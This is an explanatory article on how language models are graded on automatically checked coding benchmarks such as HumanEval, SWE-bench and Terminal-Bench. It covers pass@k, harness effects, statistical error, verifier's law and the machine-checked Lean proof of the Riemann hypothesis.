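# Coding tasks as automatically graded benchmarks for language models, and the capabilities they leave untested

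## Benchmarks and the ways of grading a language model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text and code in reply to text. They give each model the same tasks, score the answers by the same rule, and compare the totals. AI companies publish these totals when they announce a new model, and buyers read them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that scores on external benchmarks had become a routine part of choosing a model.

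Programming problems are unusual among these tests because a computer can grade a program by running it. For about two years, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was used in release announcements as the standard measure of progress in AI coding. Its prominence raises the questions of why code has become such a favoured test of language models, and what a high coding score leaves unknown about both software development and the letters, plans, advice and research that people also ask an assistant for.

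### The parts of a test

A grader is whatever decides whether an answer counts as right. It may be a program, a person or another model, and one task can have several graders, each assessing a different aspect of the work.

In early benchmarks, a model gave a single reply to each question. Many current ones test an agent, which is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a command line, where each step builds on the result of the last. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and limits is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of coding tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Two companies that run the same benchmark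 with different harnesses are therefore not measuring quite the same thing.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An arithmetic test written in difficult English has a problem with construct validity, since a child who is good at arithmetic may fail it for lack of vocabulary. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team, sure that the model can share the work of sorting incoming bug reports. The benchmark tests whether a model can write fixes, so the 70% score does not show whether it can sort reports.

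Companies also train models on verifiable rewards. In this form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check of each answer determines the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. The check can be the same program that grades a benchmark, which is one reason coding tasks interest laboratories for more than publicity.

### Five ways to grade an answer

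The simplest grader matches the reply against a fixed answer. For a question about the capital of Australia, a program looks for "Canberra". This takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, though a strict match can reject "4.2 million dollars" when the answer key has "$4,200,000". The questions can still be hard. Anthropic cites BrowseComp, a benchmark designed with questions that are hard to answer from the open web but have answers that are easy to check.

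When an answer can be worded in many ways, as in translation, a program can grade a reply by counting the words it shares with a reference text. If the reference is "The meeting is postponed until Monday", the reply "They moved the meeting to Monday" has the right meaning but shares only three of the six words, while "The meeting is not postponed until Monday" contains all six and means the opposite. Researchers have built subtler measures of similarity, but a reply can still resemble a good answer without being one.

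Running code avoids that difficulty. If the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, the grader runs the function on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 and checks that the answers are no, yes, no and yes. Any working version passes, however it is written. A similar check is possible for agents that do other jobs on a computer. When an agent replies that it has booked a flight, Anthropic advises in its guide that the grader look for the reservation in the database.

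Experts can also grade a model's output. For example, a lawyer can read a contract clause that a model has drafted and decide whether it would protect the client. Anthropic treats human experts as the gold standard and uses their verdicts to calibrate other graders, but expert grading is slow and expensive.

The last method uses a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answer. The judge usually follows a rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry different weights. For a conversation in which an agent handles a refund, the criteria might be that the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and kept to the shop's refund policy. A model judge can grade far more free-form answers than a panel of experts could. However, its grades can change from one run to the next, and someone has to check them against human grades. Benchmark designers often combine methods.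 In the refund case, a program can confirm that the money was sent while a model judge assesses the tone.

### One bug fix, from report to accepted change

Most current coding benchmarks base their tasks on how programmers work together. An invented example, Billsplit, illustrates the terms involved. It is a small free program that divides a restaurant bill among friends. Its code and the history of every change are kept in a repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share projects. One function takes an amount in cents and a number of people, and returns a list of shares.

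A user divides 1,000 cents among three people and gets 333, 333 and 333, which is one cent short. The user files an issue (a written bug report or feature request) titled "Shares do not add up to the total" and includes the example.

A volunteer finds that the problem occurs because the function discards the remainder when it divides. The volunteer rewrites it to hand out the leftover cents one at a time, then submits the new code as a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it is merged. The pull request includes a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. This test splits 1,000 cents three ways and checks that the shares add up to 1,000. It fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The repository already had a unit test that splits 900 cents three ways and checks that each share is 300. That test passes before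 and after the change, which is some evidence that the fix hasn't broken anything.

A maintainer decides which changes enter the project. Billsplit's maintainer likes the fix but asks that the odd cent always go to the first person on the list, so that the same bill is always split the same way. The volunteer agrees and adds a second new test that expects exactly 334, 333, 333. The maintainer accepts the pull request and closes the issue, whose text still includes nothing about who gets the odd cent.

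To make a benchmark task from a resolved issue, a researcher restores the repository to its state before the fix and gives a model the code and the text of the issue, but not the tests added with the fix. The model proposes its own change, and the researcher runs those tests on it.

### From punched cards to FrontierCode

Teachers were grading programs by running them about sixty years before anyone tested a language model this way. In October 1960 Jack Hollingsworth of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute published an account of an automatic grader for programming classes, which the blog post *Spelunking CACM, vol. 3 (1960)* (2021) describes. The grader ran on an IBM 650, which took its input from punched cards. It loaded a student's program, set up the input data, ran the program and compared the output with an expected value. If they differed, it stopped and punched a card recording the error.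 Hollingsworth used it with a class of over 80 and estimated that it needed about an eighth of the computer time students would have used running their own programs, and probably less than a third of the staff time.

Large-scale use of the same method on language models began with HumanEval, a set of short, self-contained Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021 with unit tests to grade the answers. In *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, published in Communications of the ACM, the Google engineer Satish Chandra compares the problems to job-interview puzzles and calls the benchmark saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for it to tell them apart. Chandra suspects this is because of better models and contamination, where a benchmark's tasks or answers are in the models' training data. Raykar, in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, advises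 ignoring HumanEval altogether.

SWE-bench, from 2023, tests models on repositories instead of puzzles. It turns resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects into tasks, much as in the Billsplit case. By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of the tasks, but flaws in the tasks caused some of the failures. OpenAI therefore worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks, and on 13 August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, against 16% of the original. These tasks are still small, with a median solution of four lines of code according to Raykar, who also notes that over 40% of the issues come from a single project, the web framework Django.

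Scores on SWE-bench Verified climbed past 80%, and in February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting them after an audit found faulty tests and memorised answers. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the data company Scale AI had released in 2025. Pro's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Pro's tasks are also larger, with a mean solution of 107 lines compared with 11 in Verified, according to Raykar.

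Pro did not last as well as its predecessor. The leading models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which an answer passes all the required tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, reports a second audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation.

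OpenAI can stop using either benchmark, but it cannot stop others from doing so. An R&D World (2026) table based on Anthropic's documents lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro in June 2026, four months after OpenAI gave up on Verified. Ganhotra observes that both laboratories have added footnotes about memorisation to such scores but continued to publish them. They have also begun to publish results from private benchmarks, such as OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", which nobody outside the company can check.

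FrontierCode appeared in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a test of whether a maintainer would accept the model's change, with maintainers writing the criteria for their own projects. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. The benchmark's publisher, Cognition, sells a coding agent and trains coding models, so it has a stake in the rankings. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder second edition on 27 October, on which the company's own SWE-2 model scored 23.9%, down from 50.0% on version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 led the published comparison of the two versions with 45.5% on version 2.0, so FrontierCode is some way from saturation.

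A new edition of a benchmark can greatly change how models compare. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests models on technical jobs done through a command line, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from its source code. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) lists it and DeepSWE among the benchmarks that developers commonly run. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on two editions of Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, all seven score between 81.5% and 92.8%, and SWE-2 ranks first, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4, the scores range from 7.6% to 57.9%, and SWE-2, at 27.3%, is about 30 percentage points behind GPT-6 Astra.

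The leading laboratories' latest releases reflect this turnover. OpenAI cited results on FrontierCode 2.0 when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on the benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. The announcement also included results for multistep professional work, science and legal assignments.

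Anthropic, which had released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days earlier, also published scores from well outside programming. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights a large gain on the Remote Labor Index but notes that the cheaper Opus 5.5 kept its lead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two benchmarks in which a judge assesses finished work. These two differ from the others in both tasks and graders, so Opus 5.5's lead on them cannot be attributed to grading alone.

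## How a program is graded by running it

HumanEval, OpenAI's set of short Python problems, uses the same basic procedure as later, larger coding benchmarks, and its tasks are small enough to follow from start to finish.

### HumanEval, from prompt to verdict

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They wrote all 164 problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large share of GitHub's public code, which contained solutions to many existing exercises.

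Each prompt gives the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a plain-English description of what the function should do. One docstring describes a function that returns True for a prime number and False for any other, with examples such as 101 (True), 6 (False) and 1 (False). The model writes the body of the function. If it starts something else, such as a second function, the evaluation software cuts it off.

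Running the function carries some risk. Code from a model is often wrong, and the public code on GitHub includes malicious programs. Chen and colleagues therefore ran every answer in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment designed to stop a program from damaging the computer or reaching the outside network. The grader calls the function on a series of inputs and compares each result with the correct one. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and an answer that fails any of them counts as wrong. The model is not given the tests, although the examples in the docstring may reveal some of them.

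Chen and colleagues printed eight of Codex's answers to the prime-number problem, and three passed. Four of the others worked for larger numbers but returned True for 1, and the last contained only a note to implement the function later. Across the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem, while the general-purpose model GPT-3 solved none.

### Why similar text is a poor guide

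Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by its similarity to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation.

The prime-number answers show the weakness of this approach. One wrong answer tries to divide the number by each integer from 2 upwards and returns True if none divides it. One correct answer is almost the same but has an extra line for the number 1. Another correct answer deals with even numbers first and then tries only odd divisors up to the square root, so its text looks different. If the first correct answer were the reference, BLEU would probably score the wrong program higher than the second correct one.

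Chen and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by calculating BLEU scores for Codex's answers to HumanEval. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher. They also argued that programmers themselves judge code by tests, since most organisations require new code to pass tests before accepting it.

### One answer or the best of many

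A model's answer can change from one attempt to the next. Chen and colleagues therefore reported their results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem passes all the tests. They generated n answers to each problem (200 in their experiments), counted the number c that passed, and calculated:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k randomly drawn answers are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all the problems.

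Suppose a model writes 10 answers to a problem and 3 are correct. A randomly chosen answer is correct 3 times in 10, so pass@1 is 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and in 21 of them all five are wrong, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

Chen and colleagues showed that a simpler formula, 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, produces estimates that are too low on average. It amounts to putting each answer back before drawing the next, so the same wrong answer can come up twice. Their own formula has no such bias. If the model's true success rate is p, any particular set of k answers is all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share of sets that are all wrong also averages (1 − p)^k.

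For someone who gets only one answer, though, 0.92 is misleading. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one answer each. With 100 answers each, it produced at least one correct answer for 77.5% of the problems, but finding that answer required the hidden tests. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%, so most of the gain from extra attempts depended on having the tests.

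The same gap appears on larger tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 17.94% of SWE-bench Lite tasks on an average attempt, but solved 32.67% in at least one of six attempts. A high pass@k is useful to a programmer who already has reliable tests and can let a model keep trying. For most other users, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, recommend the single-attempt score because it is closer to what people experience in coding tools.

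Some researchers also report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters to anyone who plans to give a model the same kind of job every day. For the model with 3 correct answers out of 10, the chance that two answers picked at random from the 10 are both correct is 3/45, or about 0.07.

### SWE-bench: tasks from merged pull requests

HumanEval uses problems and tests written for the benchmark, while *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes both from work that programmers had already done.

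SWE-bench started with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. It kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. It then split each one into two patches, which are files that list the lines to add and remove. One patch held the changes to the tests. The other held the rest of the human programmer's fix and became the reference solution, or "gold patch".

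Next, they added the new tests to the old code and ran them twice, first without the gold patch and then with it. They discarded a task if the project would not install or if no test went from failing to passing. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests called a function introduced by the gold patch, since a model would have to guess its name. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests.

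The two runs also sort the tests by the job they do in grading:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. They check whether a new patch solves the problem in the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both times. They check whether a new patch has broken something that used to work.

A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The model receives only the issue and the old code. The average issue has 195 words, and the average repository has 438,000 lines of code, far more than any model could read at once in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a search program to pick out files that seemed relevant, and the model had to reply with a patch. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, and 4.8% when given exactly the files the human programmer had edited. Current agents can search the repository themselves, run its existing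 tests and revise their work before submitting it.

To grade a patch, the evaluation software restores the old code, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure.

Billsplit, the invented bill-splitting program, had two fail-to-pass tests and one pass-to-pass test. Three possible patches would fare as follows:

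| Patch | Shares of 1,000 cents add up | Shares are 334, 333, 333 | 900 cents gives 300 each | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand out leftover cents from the top of the list | Pass | Pass | Pass | Solved |
| Round every share up to a whole cent | Fail (total is 1,002) | Fail | Pass | Not solved |
| Always add one cent to the first share | Pass | Pass | Fail (first share is 301) | Not solved |

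The last patch fixes the exact case in the bug report but breaks bills that used to split evenly. Without the pass-to-pass test, it would have counted as a solution. The result still depends on how good the tests are, so a patch that gave the odd cent to the last person would fail even though the issue allows it.

### Checking the machine instead of the code

In SWE-bench, the answer is a patch, a piece of text that the grader can apply to a clean copy of the repository. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a whole computer to work on, and the grader checks the state the agent leaves it in.

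*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a Terminal-Bench task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment with its own files and software), a set of tests and a reference solution. If the instruction were to set up a web server, for example, the tests could request a page and check the reply, regardless of which commands the agent had used.

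A check of this kind can cover work that doesn't appear in a project's code, such as installed packages, configuration settings and running processes. *SWE-Residual* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents took over Terminal-Bench tasks that other agents had begun. To hand over a machine partway through a task, the researchers replayed the first agent's commands and then saved the running processes as well as the files.

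The designer of such a task has to decide which features of the final state matter. *FACET* (2026) presents a system for generating terminal tasks whose checks ignore details such as timestamps unless the task specifies them. The system accepts a task only if its tests fail on the untouched machine and pass on the reference solution. Running SWE-bench's tests before and after the human fix serves the same purpose.

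Time and memory limits can also affect the score, because an agent may run out of either before it finishes. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers reset the limits on time, processing power and memory, and reported fewer timeouts than in version 3.0. They also removed tasks that had become too easy, which probably helps explain why scores on version 4.0 are much lower than on version 2.1.

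### How much a small lead means

A pass rate depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, much as a pollster treats the voters in a survey. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error, a measure of how far the result is likely to stray by chance, is:

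standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an 80% pass rate on 500 tasks is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Smaller benchmarks have larger standard errors. At the same pass rate, the standard error would be 3.1 points on HumanEval's 164 problems and 4.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks.

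When two models are compared, the error in both scores matters. If each scores around 80% on a separate set of 500 tasks, the lead must be about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Miller advises testing both models on the same tasks and comparing their results task by task. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so much of the error cancels out. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, a lead of about 3.5 points is enough. With either method, a one-point lead on 500 tasks, which is a difference of five tasks, is too small to show which model is better.

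These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. SWE-bench Verified draws heavily on Django, so a model that knows Django well could gain on many tasks at once. In that case the real uncertainty is greater than 1.8 points. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

Scores also vary between runs of the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Scores still varied at a setting meant to make the model's output as predictable as possible. They concluded that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

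Repeating runs helps detect small improvements, but the number of runs needed rises quickly as the improvement shrinks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. Repetition only reduces the error from variation between runs, so it cannot make up for having too few tasks, or tasks that are unlike the work a user has in mind.

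When models solve nearly every task, their scores can differ by only a task or two. In October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) introduced a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a gap of two tasks. Their 95% intervals, 98.4% to 99.8% and 98.0% to 99.6%, largely overlap.

### What the harness adds

Even a precise score depends on the harness as well as the model, and how much the harness matters varies greatly between comparisons.

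Some of the largest differences come from public leaderboards. In June 2026, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) collected nine Terminal-Bench entries that all used Claude Opus 4.6. Scores ranged from 58.0% with Anthropic's Claude Code to 79.8% with the ForgeCode harness. Sampling error cannot explain a gap of almost 22 points. However, the gap does not isolate the effect of the harness, because different teams submitted the entries and may have varied other things, such as how much computation the model could use on each task.

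Leaderboard entries also tend to come from teams that have worked hard on their harness. Brand and Denain point out that a harness built for SWE-bench Verified may not do as well on other work. They cite Claude 3.7, whose score on that benchmark rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness.

A harness can make a large difference when a model is short of working space. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) at a time, which is very little for work on a repository. Lewis compared two configurations of one harness. The first kept the full conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first configuration and 72 with the second.

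Experiments with ordinary harnesses and more generous limits have mostly found smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and most of those differences could have been due to chance because there were so few tasks. Dan and colleagues tested three models with downloadable weights on all 642 tasks of SWE-bench Pro V2, each in three harnesses. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the third.

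Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made a comparison that earlier work lacked. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%. Switching models changed 26%, and no harness was consistently best.

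They did find exceptions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, a harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger set of 445 tasks. A likely cause is that OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks, but the same two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A harness that raises one model's score can therefore lower another's, and a result on one set of tasks may not apply to another.

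These experiments suggest that switching between established harnesses usually changes a score by a few points, though the change is much larger for particular models or under tight limits. Many leads between competing models are also a few points, so a small lead may come from the harness or from chance.

The choice of harness can affect cost more than pass rates. In Vats and Golev's experiment, the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness, with similar pass rates. Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices and found smaller differences between harnesses, from under 10% for some models to a factor of three or four for another.

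## Why code is easier to grade than most other work

A coding score can depend on chance and on the harness, but it is cheap to produce because no expert has to read the code. Few other kinds of professional work can be graded without an expert.

### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives a general explanation, which is that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli is easy, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

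Checking someone else's code by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written a good set of test cases, anyone can use them to check any number of solutions quickly.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verifiability here consists of five properties, which the table applies to a bug fix with hidden tests and to a legal memo, such as advice on whether a tenant can leave a lease early.

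| Property | Bug fix with hidden tests | Legal memo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth: everyone agrees which answers are good | Developers agree on whether the tests passed, though not always on whether they were the right tests | Lawyers can defend different conclusions from the same facts |
| Speed: checking takes seconds | Usually seconds or minutes | An expert has to read the memo and may have to look up its sources |
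| Scale: a grader can check many answers at once | Many copies of the grader can run in parallel | Every extra memo takes more of an expert's time |
| Low noise: the verdict closely follows the quality of the answer | A rerun normally gives the same verdict, but faults outside the tests go unnoticed | Experts give the same text different grades |
| Graded reward: it is easy to rank many answers to one problem | The verdict is only pass or fail | Experts can rank memos, but may disagree on the order |

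Even expert graders disagree about the quality of a legal memo, which may have no single correct answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 scripts. They had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points. German law also forbids examiners to mark an answer wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, so a single answer key would not be enough.

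Averaging several graders' scores makes grades more reliable. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays in a 1968 study, the reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. But few benchmark designers can afford to hire 17 professors to grade each answer. These results are also for exams, and Nagl does not claim that they apply equally to memos written in practice.

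A test can grade a program by its behaviour, but the result of a case is a poor way to grade a court brief. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *JudgmentBench* that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours the client.

Noise in grading limits how much can be gained by choosing between answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a simulation of picking the best of 4,096 candidate answers with a grader whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. The chosen answers achieved 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect grader would have given. This matches the theoretical expectation, which is the perfect grader's improvement multiplied by the correlation.

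Bug fixes do worst on graded reward because each fix either passes or fails. Wei suggests averaging many pass-or-fail results to get a finer measure. This works for comparing models, since a model that solves a task in 7 of 10 attempts is better at it than one that solves it in 3. But it cannot rank two patches that both pass.

Some coding tasks have a natural scale. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent has to make a software library run faster. The grader measures the speedup of each function and takes the geometric mean. Even so, the final reward is 1 if the library's outputs are still correct and the mean speedup exceeds that of a reference solution, and 0 otherwise.

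As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most proposed AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have gone on to solve them. Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely adopt benchmarks that are hard to check, few cases could count against the law, so the evidence is weaker than it seems.

### Practical reasons for code's popularity

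Public repositories contain a huge supply of coding tasks, often with tests that programmers wrote for their own purposes. *SWE-Universe* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team and Zhejiang University, describes an automated system that turned GitHub pull requests into 807,693 checkable tasks in many programming languages. Legal benchmarks have no such supply. For *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts wrote reference answers and rubrics for 872 tasks at a cost of about $154,000, or roughly $177 a task.

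Once a coding task exists, grading each additional answer costs little. The total can still be large at the scale training requires, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls running the tests an important bottleneck in training agents. But the company is paying for computer time, which is easier to buy than the time of experienced lawyers.

Style also has no effect on test results. If a patch for Billsplit, the invented bill-splitting program, still returns 333, 333 and 333, it fails even if the code is elegant and the model's summary is confident. Human graders find it harder to ignore presentation. Nagl cites studies in which answers got higher grades when they were longer, used more legal jargon or were written in more legible handwriting. Model judges also tend to favour long answers.

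Coding tasks come in almost any size, so designers can replace easy ones as models improve. A HumanEval function might take a programmer a few minutes to write, while *ProgramBench* (2026) requires models to rebuild whole programs from scratch. METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, uses mostly software and research tasks, the longest of which takes roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, about the ratio of a full working day to three seconds.

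Finally, AI companies have a direct interest in the results. They employ many programmers, who can use a better coding model in their own work, including building the next model. Several also sell coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

### One grader for testing and training

A company can also use the tests that grade a benchmark to train a model on verifiable rewards. If a model in training attempts the Billsplit issue eight times and two of its patches pass, those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, without anyone having to read the patches.

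*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) was an early use of this method on whole repositories. It provides 2,438 training tasks in almost the same form as SWE-bench's but takes them from other repositories to avoid contamination.

SWE-Universe applies the idea on a far larger scale. According to the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the system builds each task much as SWE-bench does, and an agent tries to repair any grading script that fails to distinguish the old code from the fixed code. The Qwen Team trained models on these tasks and reported that Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified after this training.

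A score like this can reflect real skill at fixing bugs, but the model was trained on tasks in the same format as the benchmark, with a written issue, a prepared repository and tests that decide whether a fix is accepted. It may do less well when a colleague describes a problem vaguely and no tests exist.

In January 2026, a METR researcher described the resulting problem for benchmark designers: "anything automatically gradable can be an RL environment" (RL means reinforcement learning). Companies already train their models extensively on such environments. To avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, gradable benchmark tasks would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

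Automatic grading could make the skills it measures improve first. Wei argues that neural networks learn most when they can take many training steps and each step provides a lot of information about what worked. A grader that reliably grades thousands of attempts makes this possible. Wei therefore expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others.

METR's measurements only partly fit this prediction. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Time horizons are fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. The METR researcher attributes the difference to causes such as poor perception. A program can often check the results of these tasks, so easy grading does not guarantee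 fast progress if a model lacks another ability the task needs.

### Mathematics, games and formal proof

Some subjects other than code also have mechanical graders. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* sets three conditions for a dependable one: its verdicts must be correct, grading must take far less work than producing an answer, and a model trained against it must not be able to learn how to get false answers accepted. The paper finds such graders in program execution, the rules of games and the checking of formal proofs.

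In chess, the rules determine who has won, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Some puzzles have all five of Wei's properties. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve system has searched for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. It proposes many solutions, tests each one, and can rank them all because a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Games and puzzles are good for research on learning and search, but few businesses would choose an assistant based on how well it plays chess.

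Math problems with fixed answers have been a standard test of language models for years, but grading them requires an answer key, so somebody has to solve each problem first. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that without the key, checking an answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it. But a programmer can sometimes write a test for code without having a solution. For example, anyone can check that Billsplit's shares add up to the total without knowing how to fix the function.

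A final answer can also be right when the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes this weakness and reports that GPT-5 Pro had already scored over 96.5% on AIME 2024, a math competition with short numerical answers. The paper instead uses olympiad problems, most of which require a written proof. People spent more than 500 hours checking 200 model-written solutions step by step.

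In late 2025, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was cited as the "grand example" of a problem whose solution would be hard to verify. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

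The Lean community certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct overnight, though no one could have read it in that time. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, where experts had already vetted the wording. Several separately written programs then checked the proof itself.

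Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the process. Rubinstein (2026) published the scripts for one set of checks, which covered all 175,187 files, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run.

A grader can establish that an answer is right without helping anyone understand it. In this case, certainty came before a full explanation of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein's guide to the proof was 265 pages long in its draft of 22 November and still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

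Lean's checkers are programs too, so they can contain bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in software, including Lean's official checker. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would have to get past several programs. One of them can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

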